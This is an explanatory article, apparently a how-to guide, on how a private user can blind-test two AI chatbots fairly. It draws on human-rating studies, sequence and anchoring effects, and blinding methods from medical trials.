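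An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models blind. According to VentureBeat, the site showed pairs of answers to the same prompt for 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then revealed which model the visitor had favored. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but many preferred GPT-4o. There was no full tally, and people who got a surprising result may have been more likely to post it.

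The site was more useful to individual visitors, because it could show them that their blind choices didn't match their stated loyalty. But they would need a lopsided result to learn much, since someone with no preference would still get a split of 13 to 7 or wider in about one in four 20-round tests. The developer had also instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, because people could otherwise tell them apart too easily. This made the models harder to identify, but it probably removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

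Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran a more careful comparison. It had 490 paid raters hold 850 conversations with both models on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice or venting about a bad day. The raters wrote their own prompts and saw the models only as "Model A" and "Model B", in random order. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called 9% a tie.

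Surge AI calls this a slight preference in one place and a clear one in another, but "slight" is more accurate. If each conversation counts as an independent vote, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap is about −1 to +11 points, so the raters as a group may have had no preference. They also averaged fewer than two conversations each, too few to show whether any individual rater consistently preferred GPT-4o.

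The raters' reasons are more informative than the totals. One rater preferred GPT-4o because it felt like talking to a friend, while GPT-5 gave useful advice but missed how vulnerable they felt. Raters also flagged GPT-4o less often for sounding robotic. People online were making the same complaints about GPT-5, but these raters didn't know which model was which. Some people evidently preferred the older model for the answers themselves, so knowing the model's name doesn't explain all of the complaints.

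The Surge AI study doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's defenders would have preferred it without knowing the models' names, because the raters were not the people who had complained. Some of those defenders might have chosen GPT-5. The study also left out science and advanced reasoning, so its result would be a poor guide for someone who mostly needs spreadsheet formulas.

### Whether the name is legitimate evidence

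Hiding the assistants' names also keeps the user from considering their track records. Suppose the user asks both assistants to summarize a contract in a language the user can't read, and both summaries look fine. If A has a long record of accurate translation and B has none, it is reasonable to trust A's summary more.

Readers without expertise may notice very little of what makes an answer good. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated chatbots' answers to questions about abuse carried out through phones, apps and other technology. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers experts had judged perfect and the rest. Only 22 answers were perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a user without expertise who relied on blind grades alone might be choosing by style.

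A model's record should affect the decision, as the objection says, but it need not affect each grade. The comparison is meant to test whether A deserves its reputation on this user's work, and grades already influenced by that reputation can't show this. Knowing the name also lets advertising, habit and a colleague's enthusiasm influence the grade, and the user can't separate these effects from the record's once the grade is given. The user should therefore grade what they can see in each answer without knowing which model wrote it, then add what they know about reliability in a separate step, with the numbers written down.

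For example, suppose B leads by 0.3 points in blind grading, but the user could not check the figures that both assistants copied from scanned invoices. A bookkeeper later checks a separate batch and finds a wrong figure in 2% of A's answers and 6% of B's. On the scale for letters, one point was worth about two minutes, so an error that takes an hour to put right costs 30 points:

reliability adjustment = (0.06 − 0.02) × 30 = 1.2 points in A's favor

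A now leads by 0.9 points. If an error takes only 15 minutes to fix, its penalty is 7.5 points, the adjustment falls to 0.3, and the two assistants are level. The choice therefore depends on how long an error takes to fix, which the user can look into further. They would not know this if they had quietly taken a point off B's answers for being "less reliable". The adjustment must cover only mistakes that they couldn't see while grading, or they will penalize B twice for the same error.

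An assistant's record is good evidence if it comes from checking the current version on similar documents. A general reputation is much weaker evidence, because it may rest on other tasks or on a version that the company has since replaced. A small check is also weak evidence. If the bookkeeper had checked only 50 answers from each assistant, the result would be one error against three, and that difference could easily be chance.

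A user who knows which model wrote each answer may also look harder for mistakes in one than in the other. Checking the less reliable assistant more closely makes sense in daily work, but it can skew a comparison because the user will find more mistakes wherever they look harder. They should give both answers the same checks and save the extra caution for after the comparison.

The name also matters because the user will see it every day after the comparison, and enjoying work with an assistant they believe in is a real benefit. For someone who wants company or encouragement, that enjoyment may be a large part of the assistant's value, and they can add it as another separate item. For office letters it should count for little, because the customer who receives the letter doesn't know which assistant wrote it.

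## How order, position and earlier grades change a grade

Even if the user doesn't know who wrote an answer, the grade can depend on where the answer appears and what the user read beforehand. Suppose A has written a summary whose settled grade is 7. Four effects could change what the user records:

| Effect | Situation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect | The summary is on the right of the screen, beside an equally good one from B | The user picks A's summary slightly more than half the time |
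| Sequence effect | The user has just read a brilliant letter | 6 by contrast, or 8 if the good impression carries over |
| Anchoring | A colleague has mentioned giving the summary a 9 | 7.5 |
| Drift | It is the fiftieth answer of the evening, and the user has become stricter | 6.5 |

### Position on the screen

People seem to favor one position only slightly, if at all. In PRISM-X, the model in the last of four positions took 28.6% of first places, compared with 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% for the other three. The odds ratio for the last position was 1.19. Kirk and colleagues link this preference to the way readers of left-to-right languages spread their attention across a screen. If the same ratio applied to two equally good answers, the favored side would win about 54% of the time.

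Another experiment, reported in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), found no preference for the first or second answer. In it, 300 people each chose the more helpful answer in ten pairs, with the sides randomized. They made nearly 3,000 choices, so an average preference of three percentage points would probably have shown up. But opposite preferences cancel out in an average, and ten choices are too few to reveal one person's preference. A single user may therefore still favor one position.

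AI judges can be far more biased by position than people are. When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants and held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2%. Such figures are a poor guide to a user's own bias, because the human participants had a much weaker preference, and it was for the last position.

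Position within an answer may matter more than position on the screen. De Langis and colleagues tracked what participants read by blurring the text and having them uncover it with the mouse. Participants skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they later rejected. They may have seen early that it was worse, but a user who stops halfway through a letter will miss a wrong refund amount in its last line. It helps to read both answers to the end before grading either.

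### Why good answers lose by coming first

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied sequence effects using a task with correct answers. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked where each belonged in the whole set, from the smallest tenth (a score of 1) to the largest tenth (10). The workers could not go back and change their scores, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. Each of the 120 possible orders went to two workers.

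Circles that came first got similar scores whatever their size, while those that came last got scores that were further apart. The two smallest circles scored higher when they came early, and the largest scored higher when it came late, though its score changed less. A grader who has seen only one item doesn't know how it compares with the rest of its group, so they give it a middling score to leave room for better and worse ones. This lowers the score of a good item and raises that of a bad one.

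Wang and Pananjady describe this caution with a simple formula:

score = r / (t + 1)

Here t is the item's place in the sequence, and r is its rank among the items so far, counting up from the worst. The first item always scores 1/2, because t and r are both 1. The last of five items scores 5/6 if it is the best and 1/6 if it is the worst. On a scale from 0 to 10, the best item would get 5 in first place and 8.3 in last place. Wang and Pananjady prove that a grader who knows nothing beforehand and wants to minimize the squared error from the final ranking should score exactly this way. The bunching is therefore a sensible response to missing information, and even a careful grader can produce it.

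The effect was less extreme in the real workers than in the formula. They gave larger circles higher scores even when the circle came first, perhaps because they had seen some shapes in the instructions and knew how big their screens were.

In a second experiment, 25 workers saw the five smallest of ten circles and then the five largest, while another 25 saw the five largest twice. Both groups ended with the same five circles, but the first group rated them 8.99 on average and the second group rated them 6.78, down from 7.94 the first time it saw them.

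Contrast can make graders score two items in the wrong order even when they remember the right order. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles, then the three largest, and finally the second smallest. Of these workers, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given it a lower score. When another 50 workers saw the sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 scored the pair in the right order.

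The remedy should also work for letters, even though circles are much simpler and the workers had no criteria to apply. The bunching comes from not knowing what the other items are like, and a user who has graded 20 practice answers already has some idea of the range. By the formula, the best answer so far would score 5 out of 10 if it came first and about 9.5 after 20 practice answers.

Evidence from graders of text is more limited. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), people rated texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression from an interview, but it matches the contrast effect in the experiments with circles.

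An earlier answer can also pull the next answer's grade toward its own. Wang and Pananjady cite studies of sports judging that found both this effect and its opposite, contrast. The pull occurs when judges focus on how a performance resembles the one before. Because a user doesn't know which way the previous answer moved a grade, they can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

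The order of the criteria can also affect a grade. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier research in which annotators labeled tweets for both hate speech and offensive language, and switching the order of the two questions changed how often they found each. The user should go through a checklist in the same order for every answer.

### Numbers seen before grading

A benchmark rank or a colleague's score can act as an anchor even when it has little to do with the answer in front of the user. The closest experiments come from recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or a product. For *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) had 206 people watch the same episode of a situation comedy and rate it out of 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of their own rating:

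| Prediction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.22 |
| 4.5, shown before the episode | 3.48 |
| 4.5, shown after the episode | 3.43 |
| 1.5, shown before the episode | 2.78 |
| 1.5, shown after the episode | 2.88 |
| 4.5, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 3.08 |
| 1.5, from the same unfinished system | 2.83 |

The two predictions shown before the episode differed by 3 points and made the average ratings differ by 0.70 points, about 23% as much. The effect was about as large when people saw the prediction after watching, so it probably influenced how they chose a rating rather than how they experienced the episode. So for a private user, looking up a model's benchmark rank after reading its answer but before grading it is about as risky as looking it up before reading.

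People gave less weight to a number they had reason to doubt. When the prediction came from an unfinished system, the gap shrank to 0.25 points, which is small enough to be chance. A benchmark the user respects will therefore probably influence them more than a stranger's score on Reddit. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, adds that the effect grows in proportion to how far the researchers shift the prediction. If grades for letters shifted as much as ratings for comedies, hearing that a colleague gave an answer a 9 instead of a 6 would raise the user's own grade by about 0.7 points. This is a rough estimate, because a user with written criteria may be harder to influence.

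The user's own earlier grade can be an anchor too. In *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003), people rated films they had already rated. Adomavicius and colleagues summarize the results: people were highly consistent when they saw no predicted rating, but when they saw one a point above or below their original rating, their new ratings moved toward it. A user who can see their first grade while grading an answer again will probably stay close to it, and so appear more consistent than they are.

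A whole answer can act as an anchor if the user treats it as the model of a good answer. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested this with two programs that analyze the grammar of sentences. Five trained students produced three answer keys by correcting a person's analysis and the output of each program, without knowing which source they were correcting.

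| Answer key based on | First program's score | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| The first program's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| The second program's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs scored equally well against the key based on human work, but each led by about 4 points when the students had built the key from its output. The students had kept some of the programs' choices that they would not have made themselves. A user would make the same mistake by editing A's summary into an ideal version and grading B's against it. Blinding would not prevent this, since the students didn't know the source either. This is another reason to check facts against the original documents.

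### Fatigue and growing strictness

A grader's strictness can jump from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, annotators marked the examples they found annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. This looks like a session effect, a shift in strictness shared by all the grades from one sitting. But the team had also analyzed the first batch before the second was labeled, which could have made the annotator more alert to the habit.

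Over several weeks, graders can also speed up and give the same grade more times in a row. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 seconds. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, mostly because of two of the students. Agreement among the three fell from 92 to 60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

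The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three students' labels for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The evidence doesn't support blaming the drop in agreement on faster labeling. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had leveled off.

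The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and exams, so the study can't separate the effect of the gap from tiredness or pressure. Disagreement among three people also doesn't show how far any one of them has drifted. For a private user, working faster is not in itself a sign of worse grading. A run of identical grades is a better reason to take a break, provided the answers are in random order. Otherwise, several answers of the same quality may have been next to each other.

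### Why interleaving works

The user can keep most drift out of the comparison by interleaving the answers, alternating between A and B instead of grading all of one assistant's answers first. Suppose two equally good assistants each answer the same 30 prompts, giving the user 60 answers to grade. Suppose also that the user becomes 0.02 points stricter with every answer, which adds up to a little over a point by the end.

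If they grade all of A's answers first, B's come 30 places later on average, and A gets an undeserved lead of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 points. Other orders do much better:

| Order of grading | Error in A's average lead |
|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 0.6 points in A's favor every time |
| All 60 answers shuffled together | Typically about 0.09 points, in either direction |
| Both answers to a prompt together, with a coin toss for which comes first | Typically less than 0.01 points, in either direction |

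Shuffling all 60 answers turns the false lead into random noise, because chance then decides which assistant has more of its answers late in the session. Grading the two answers to each prompt one after the other also removes most of that noise, because the user's strictness barely changes between one answer and the next.

Grading in pairs also protects against sudden changes in strictness. If the user is half a point stricter on Tuesday than on Monday, grading A on Monday and B on Tuesday gives A a half-point advantage. If the user instead grades some pairs on each day, the shift cancels out within each pair. In the study of rhetorical habits, items similarly appeared in random order, so a change in strictness affected every group of papers alike and distorted comparisons between them less than the absolute rates.

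Wang and Pananjady's formula gives another reason to keep pairs together. Under the formula, two neighboring items always get scores in the right order, but items far apart may not, as with the first and last circles.

### What random order leaves in place

If the user tosses a coin to decide which answer in each pair goes on the left, a preference for one side of the screen helps A on some prompts and B on others, so it adds noise instead of bias. With only a few prompts, the sides can still be uneven. With five, there is a 38% chance that A appears on the same side at least four times. The user can avoid this by putting each assistant on each side equally often and choosing at random which prompts get which order.

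Wang and Pananjady point out that random order in competitions is fair on average, but each competition uses only one order, so a skater who performs early has no second chance. They cite a study of figure skating which found that performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. A user with 30 pairs is better off than the skater because a separate coin toss decides the order of each pair.

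Contrast within a pair is harder to remove. Suppose A's answer deserves an 8 and B's a 6, and the user pushes the grade of whichever they read second half a point away from the first. If they read A first, they give A an 8 and B a 5.5. If they read B first, they give B a 6 and A an 8.5. The gap is 2.5 points instead of 2 in either order, so randomizing the order doesn't correct it. The better answer still wins, but the exaggerated gap could mislead a user who is deciding whether A is worth a higher price.

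The average lead can also shrink. In the five invented prompts from the start, A won two by wide margins and B won three by one point. Adding half a point to every gap cuts A's average lead from 1.0 to 0.9 points, because B wins more often. Comparing each answer with the saved examples instead of its neighbor should reduce the contrast. Shuffling all 60 answers would also keep most pairs apart, but drift would add a little more noise and the user would have to reread each prompt.

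Randomizing the order of answers doesn't stop a model's known score or rank from influencing its grades. If the user can tell which answers are model A's and remembers that A tops a public ranking, that memory can raise A's grades wherever its answers appear.

A tired user may also be less able to tell good answers from bad ones. If they give nearly everything a 7, their grades will differ little even where one assistant is much better. Random order spreads these grades over both assistants and all kinds of prompts, so that the spreadsheet problems, for example, don't all come at the end. It can't restore differences the user failed to notice, so they should stop for the day when their attention fades and continue with new pairs later.

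## Hiding model names and shuffling answers by hand

From the start, Chatbot Arena hid the models' names from its voters. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) described its contests as "anonymous, randomized battles". The website can do this because software fetches the answers and keeps track of the names. A private user has to gather the answers and then grade them without knowing which model wrote each one.

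### The procedure

These steps are for two assistants and 40 prompts, and need only a spreadsheet:

1. Write out all 40 prompts, and change none of them after the first answer arrives.
2. Collect the answers under equal settings. Start a new conversation for each prompt, switch off memory and personal instructions, provide the same files and tools, and keep the first answer.
3. Delete model names, company names and standard sign-offs, by the same rule in every answer.
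4. Give each answer its own random code, such as K7.
5. Put A's answer on the left for 20 prompts and on the right for the other 20, chosen at random.
6. Shuffle the prompts, but keep the two answers to each prompt together.
7. Mix in a few pairs a second time under new codes, as hidden repeats.
8. Save the key in a separate file, out of sight.
9. Grade each pair, then guess which answer is A's.
10. Save a dated copy of all the grades and guesses, and only then open the key.

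The user should decide in advance how to handle technical failures and refusals. For example, they might repeat a prompt once after a technical failure but keep a refusal as the assistant's answer. Rerunning weak answers from only one assistant would bias the comparison in its favor by giving it a second chance.

To assign sides, the user types "A" in 20 cells of a column and "B" in the next 20, fills the neighboring column with random numbers, and sorts both columns by those numbers. The sorted letters show which assistant's answer goes on the left for each prompt. Tossing a coin for each prompt is simpler, but it produces a split of 26 to 14 or worse about 8% of the time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, states that coin-like randomization can be relied on to give similar group sizes in trials of several hundred people, and suggests methods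 that force a balance in smaller ones.

To do this on paper, the user prints every answer in the same font, writes the model's name on the back of each sheet and tapes a folded strip over it. They put each pair of answers in a plain envelope with A's sheet on top, shuffle the envelopes and deal them into two piles of 20. In one pile, they swap the order of the two sheets in each envelope without reading them, then shuffle all the envelopes together. The top sheet in each envelope goes on the left. Medical trials also use sealed, opaque envelopes, and one trial quoted in the CONSORT guide lined them with aluminum foil so that nobody could read the contents against a bright light.

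The key must stay closed until grading ends because the user could otherwise stop whenever their favorite was ahead. According to the CONSORT guide, testing a trial's data at five interim points, each at the usual 5% threshold, raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Looking at the key early would also teach the user each assistant's style. The user can give the key to a colleague or schedule an e-mail that returns it after the last grading session.

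### Six rows of the sheet

These rows use the scores of the five invented prompts from the start, plus one hidden repeat. Each answer's score follows its code:

| Row | Prompt | Left | Right | Preferred | Guess for left | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Press notice | K7: 8 | T2: 7 | Left | A | Headings |
| 9 | Complaint letter | M4: 9 | R9: 4 | Left | A | Better letter |
| 14 | Meeting summary | D3: 7 | W8: 6 | Left | B | Short opening |
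| 22 | Polite refusal | H5: 6 | C1: 7 | Right | A | Wordy |
| 27 | Spreadsheet formula | P6: 5 | Z4: 8 | Right | B | Worse formula |
| 41 | Meeting summary | J2: 7 | L8: 7 | None | B | Hunch |

After opening the key, the user replaces the codes with names and subtracts B's score from A's:

| Row | Prompt | Left | Right | Paired difference | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Press notice | B: 8 | A: 7 | −1 | Wrong |
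| 9 | Complaint letter | A: 9 | B: 4 | +5 | Right |
| 14 | Meeting summary | B: 7 | A: 6 | −1 | Right |
| 22 | Polite refusal | A: 6 | B: 7 | −1 | Right |
| 27 | Spreadsheet formula | B: 5 | A: 8 | +3 | Right |
| 41 | Meeting summary (repeat) | A: 7 | B: 7 | 0 | Wrong |

The average of the first five differences is +1.0. Row 41 shows the same two answers as row 14 with the sides swapped, so the user leaves it out of the average and uses it to measure rater noise.

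Each answer needs its own code because a reader who sees the same label on all of a model's answers will soon form an opinion of that label. Liip, which builds chatbots for organizations, describes a similar precaution in *Blind testing your chatbot arena style*. It changes the order of the two answers across questions and evaluators so that nobody learns to expect the better answer on one side.

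### Blinding oneself

Whoever collects the answers may remember which assistant wrote each one. People who test drugs on themselves have a similar problem, because they fill their own capsules. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues, 2021) describes a way around it for people who already planned to microdose, or regularly take small amounts of a psychedelic such as LSD.

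Participants put their doses into opaque capsules and left other capsules empty as placebos. They packed each week's capsules into an envelope with a QR code, shuffled the envelopes and drew four for a four-week trial. Scanning the code showed the researchers what each capsule held, but the participants couldn't read it and never had the key. The trial was completed by 191 people and cost an estimated 0.5–1% as much as an equivalent clinical study.

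The blinding worked only partly. Participants guessed a capsule's contents correctly 72% of the time. Three-quarters of the capsules were placebos, a proportion participants could work out while packing them, and guessing at random in that proportion would have been right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Calling every capsule a placebo would have been right about 75% of the time, so the raw percentage is hard to interpret without the chance level. Most people who recognized a microdose noticed bodily sensations or changes in perception, and larger doses were easier to recognize.

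The guesses explained most of the apparent benefit. Participants rated their mood 4.6 points higher on microdose days, but once the team accounted for the guesses, the difference shrank to 1.5 points, which was small enough to be chance. In 21 of 22 comparisons between capsules with the same contents, participants gave significantly better ratings to those they believed were microdoses. Some participants who had taken only placebos didn't believe it until they checked their leftover envelopes.

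The trial is encouraging for a private user because people managed to prepare their own blinded materials, although the team couldn't check how closely they followed the instructions. But an opaque capsule hides its contents, whereas a grader has to read the letter. The user can keep preparation and grading apart in three ways:

| Method | What the user sees before grading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
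| A helper collects and codes the answers | Only the prompts | Takes up someone else's time, and the helper sees the documents |
| A short script does it | Only the prompts | The answers may differ from those in the app |
| The user does it, then waits some days | All the answers, if only briefly | The user may remember some of them |

A helper is the best choice for most people, because the helper can use the same apps as the user and doesn't need to judge the answers. Two colleagues who both want to compare assistants can prepare each other's sheets. The helper should follow a written rule for removing names, to avoid tidying one assistant's answers more than the other's.

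A script can request the answers through the companies' APIs, assign the codes and save the key without showing anyone the text. But the consumer app may add its own instructions or use different settings. For example, VentureBeat reported that the public blind test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o used a version of GPT-5 that did no extended "thinking" before it answered. Visitors who relied on the thinking mode were therefore not testing the version they used.

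Waiting is the weakest method, and no evidence shows how many days are enough. A user who copies the answers without reading them and waits a week will forget most of the wording, but may still remember that A invented an order number. They can write "remembered" in the clue column for any pair they remember this way, then check whether the result changes when those pairs are left out.

### How style gives a model away

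Someone who has never seen the answers before can sometimes tell which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shuffling the words within each answer hardly lowered its accuracy, so word choice alone reveals much about the source. For these five models, accuracy was about 50% using only the first word or word fragment of each answer.

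A user hasn't studied 10,000 labeled answers, and a classifier for four smaller models was right 40% of the time with only 10 training examples. But someone who reads A's answers every day has had plenty of practice. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) cites a study by Russell and colleagues in which people with frequent experience of AI-generated text were better at detecting AI-generated news.

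A user can also recognize a model by combining clues from many answers. In *Forty Questions* (2026), ten models answered more than 90 questions each under random code names. The scorer compared each set of answers with profiles of 94 known models, recorded a guess before reading the key, and identified all ten. With only the 20 most useful questions, the scorer identified eight. The scorer could combine a model's answers because they shared one code name. A user who gives every answer its own code has to recognize the model from each answer alone.

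Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues tested four sizes of one Qwen model, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. Hiding the names should therefore work better when a user is choosing between two sizes of a model, but successive versions can still differ visibly, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did.

If one assistant usually takes three seconds to answer and the other takes twenty, the user can tell them apart before reading anything. Collecting the answers in advance removes this clue. A user who cares about waiting times can measure them with a stopwatch and adjust the result for them afterwards, as with reliability.

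Length is harder to hide, because cutting an answer changes what the user is grading. They can give both assistants the same word limit in the prompt, but should do so only if they would normally set one. Otherwise they will be testing how well the assistants write to a limit that doesn't exist in their work.

### Whether to remove the formatting

Removing headings, bullet points and bold text does little to disguise a model from a classifier. When Sun and colleagues told the four smaller models to answer in plain text, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%, and a limit of one paragraph and 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. A human reader may depend more on visible formatting, but Sun and colleagues didn't test people.

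Having another model rewrite both answers doesn't solve the problem either. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% after rewriting, and the user would be grading the rewriter's prose as well as the assistants' ideas.

Removing the formatting may also make an answer less useful. Numbered steps, for example, help someone who is typing a spreadsheet formula while reading. Medicine has a similar trade-off. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* points out that blinding departs from real-world experience, which can make a trial less relevant to routine care.

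The user should grade each answer in the form they would use. If they always paste letters into an e-mail as plain text, they lose nothing by removing the formatting before grading. For spreadsheet help, they should keep lists and tables but give both answers the same font, heading size and bullet style.

If the user can't decide whether to remove formatting, they can grade a random half of the pairs in plain text and the other half with formatting. Suppose model A leads by 0.2 points in plain text and 1.2 with formatting. If the user guesses correctly which model wrote which answer about 55% of the time in both halves, the formatting probably has some value of its own. If correct guesses rise from 55% in plain text to 90% with formatting, the extra point could instead come from recognizing A. With 20 pairs in each half, only differences about this large would mean much.

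### Long conversations and tools

A conversation gives the user more chances to recognize a model, and the user can't collect the replies in advance because each new message depends on the last reply. In its comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, Surge AI partly solved this by streaming live replies and reassigning the models' labels for each conversation, so a rater couldn't carry an opinion of one label into the next.

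A helper can pass messages between the user and both assistants, showing the replies only once both are ready. This hides the assistants' names and how fast each one replies, but it is slow, so the user might do it for five typical conversations and grade single answers for the rest. The user could also give both assistants the same opening exchange and grade only the next reply. This is quick, but it doesn't measure how well each assistant would have led the conversation up to that point.

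When assistants use tools, such as searching the web or editing a file, the steps shown often reveal the product. The user can then grade only the finished work. *WebDev Arena* (Willison, 2024) describes a site of the same name, from the Chatbot Arena team, that does this for programming. Two models write code for the same request, the site runs it, and the visitor compares the two working web pages side by side. An office user can have a colleague rename the two finished spreadsheets and remove any author details stored in the files.

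A finished spreadsheet doesn't show that one assistant asked six needless questions or deleted a column and had to restore it. The user can record such problems while the names are visible, using counts and times such as minutes spent, corrections needed and files damaged. These are harder to bias than an impression of how smoothly the work went. In the microdosing trial, participants' guesses shifted how they rated themselves but did not significantly change their scores on cognitive tests.

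### Testing the blinding with guesses

To check how well the names stayed hidden, the user can guess which answer in each pair came from model A. They write down the guess only after both scores are final, so that it can't influence them. This doesn't remove suspicions formed while reading. In the microdosing trial, the guess was also the last question, yet 86% of participants later said they had been wondering about the capsule before anyone asked.

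The form should require a guess, because "don't know" can mean different things. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) report that 29% of patients chose "don't know" at one site of a heart trial and 72% at another, and they attribute the difference to how staff and patients interacted. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, a study of 26 people in a surgical trial, replacing "don't know" with forced guesses changed which of the two groups seemed better blinded. A user with no idea can pick a side at random and write "hunch" as the clue.

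Suppose the user guesses right on 28 of the 40 pairs, not counting hidden repeats. This is 70%, compared with 50% by chance. Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, gives the 95% interval:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right guesses (0.70), n is the number of guesses (40) and z is 1.96:

interval = (0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096 = 0.55 to 0.82

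The interval of 55% to 82% lies above 50%, so the user could probably tell the assistants apart to some degree. Someone guessing by coin toss would get 28 or more right in only about one of every 120 such tests. The calculation counts one guess per pair because attributing the left answer to A also attributes the right one to the other assistant.

Medical researchers often convert such results into an index that Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. In its simplest form it is:

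Bang index = 2 × share of right guesses − 1

The index is 0 for random guessing, 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong. Here it is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.64. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as improvised limits for acceptable blinding, but advise readers to look at the estimate and its interval instead of relying on a cutoff. The user's interval extends below 0.2 and above 0.3. In an experiment that the paper cites, renowned soloists tried new and old violins without knowing which was which. Of their 64 definite guesses, 33 were right, about as many as expected from random guessing.

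The index also shows how much bias can remain when blinding is imperfect. Suppose that believing an answer to be A's adds 1 point to its lead over the other. With the names visible, A gains 1 point on every pair. If the user instead guesses correctly on 70% of the pairs, A gains a point on those and loses one on the other 30%, so its average lead is 0.4 points too high, which is the index multiplied by the bias. Poor blinding is still better than none, at least if a suspicion affects the grade no more than certainty would.

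### What right guesses can mean

Correct guesses don't prove that the grades are biased, because the user may have inferred the model from the quality of the answer. Medical researchers disagree about whether such guesses are worth collecting. CONSORT recommended reporting them in 2001 and later dropped the recommendation. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) defends the practice with a trial of vitamin C for colds, where the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet. The vitamin seemed to work, but not among participants who hadn't worked out what they were taking.

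The epidemiologist David Sackett called testing the blinding a "mug's game". In his example, a trial of two drugs for preventing strokes, the doctors had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone was better than aspirin, so they assumed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin turned out to be more effective, so the doctors' guesses came from their hunch rather than from a leak of the drug's name.

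Patients in a fertility study made the same inference. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked women whether they had received a real procedure or a sham. Among the women who became pregnant and made a guess at the end, all nine who had the real procedure and five of the eight who had the sham guessed that they had received the real one. The trials found no evidence that the procedure affected the chance of pregnancy.

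A user might think, "This letter is better, so it must be A's." If A really is better, the user will often guess right without having favored it. If B is better, the user will often guess wrong, so a score of 12 out of 40 would suggest a mistaken belief about which assistant is better, not especially good blinding.

The effect on the result can be large. Suppose A leads by 1.5 points on average in the 28 pairs that the user guessed right and trails by 1.0 in the 12 that they guessed wrong. The overall lead is (28 × 1.5 − 12 × 1.0) / 40 = 0.75 points. If the user graded fairly and then guessed that the better answer was A's, the lead is sound. But if they added points to whichever answer they believed was A's, and A's true lead was the same in both groups of pairs, then:

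true lead + bias = 1.5

true lead − bias = −1.0

Adding the two equations gives a true lead of 0.25 points, and subtracting them gives a bias of 1.25. The same 40 guesses therefore fit a lead of either 0.75 or 0.25 points, and the scores alone can't show which is right.

The clue column helps separate the two explanations. Webster and colleagues recommend asking people both what they believe and why, because a patient may guess which treatment they received from its side effects or from feeling better. "Better letter" is like feeling better, while "Opens with a heading" is like a side effect, since it identifies the model without showing that the answer is good.

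Suppose the user bases 20 guesses on style and gets 17 right, and bases another 20 on quality and gets 11 right. The user can then clearly recognize the models by their style, and bias could have affected the grades. If 11 of the style guesses and 17 of the quality guesses were right instead, there would be less reason to worry. But people don't always know what led them to a guess, so the clues they report aren't conclusive.

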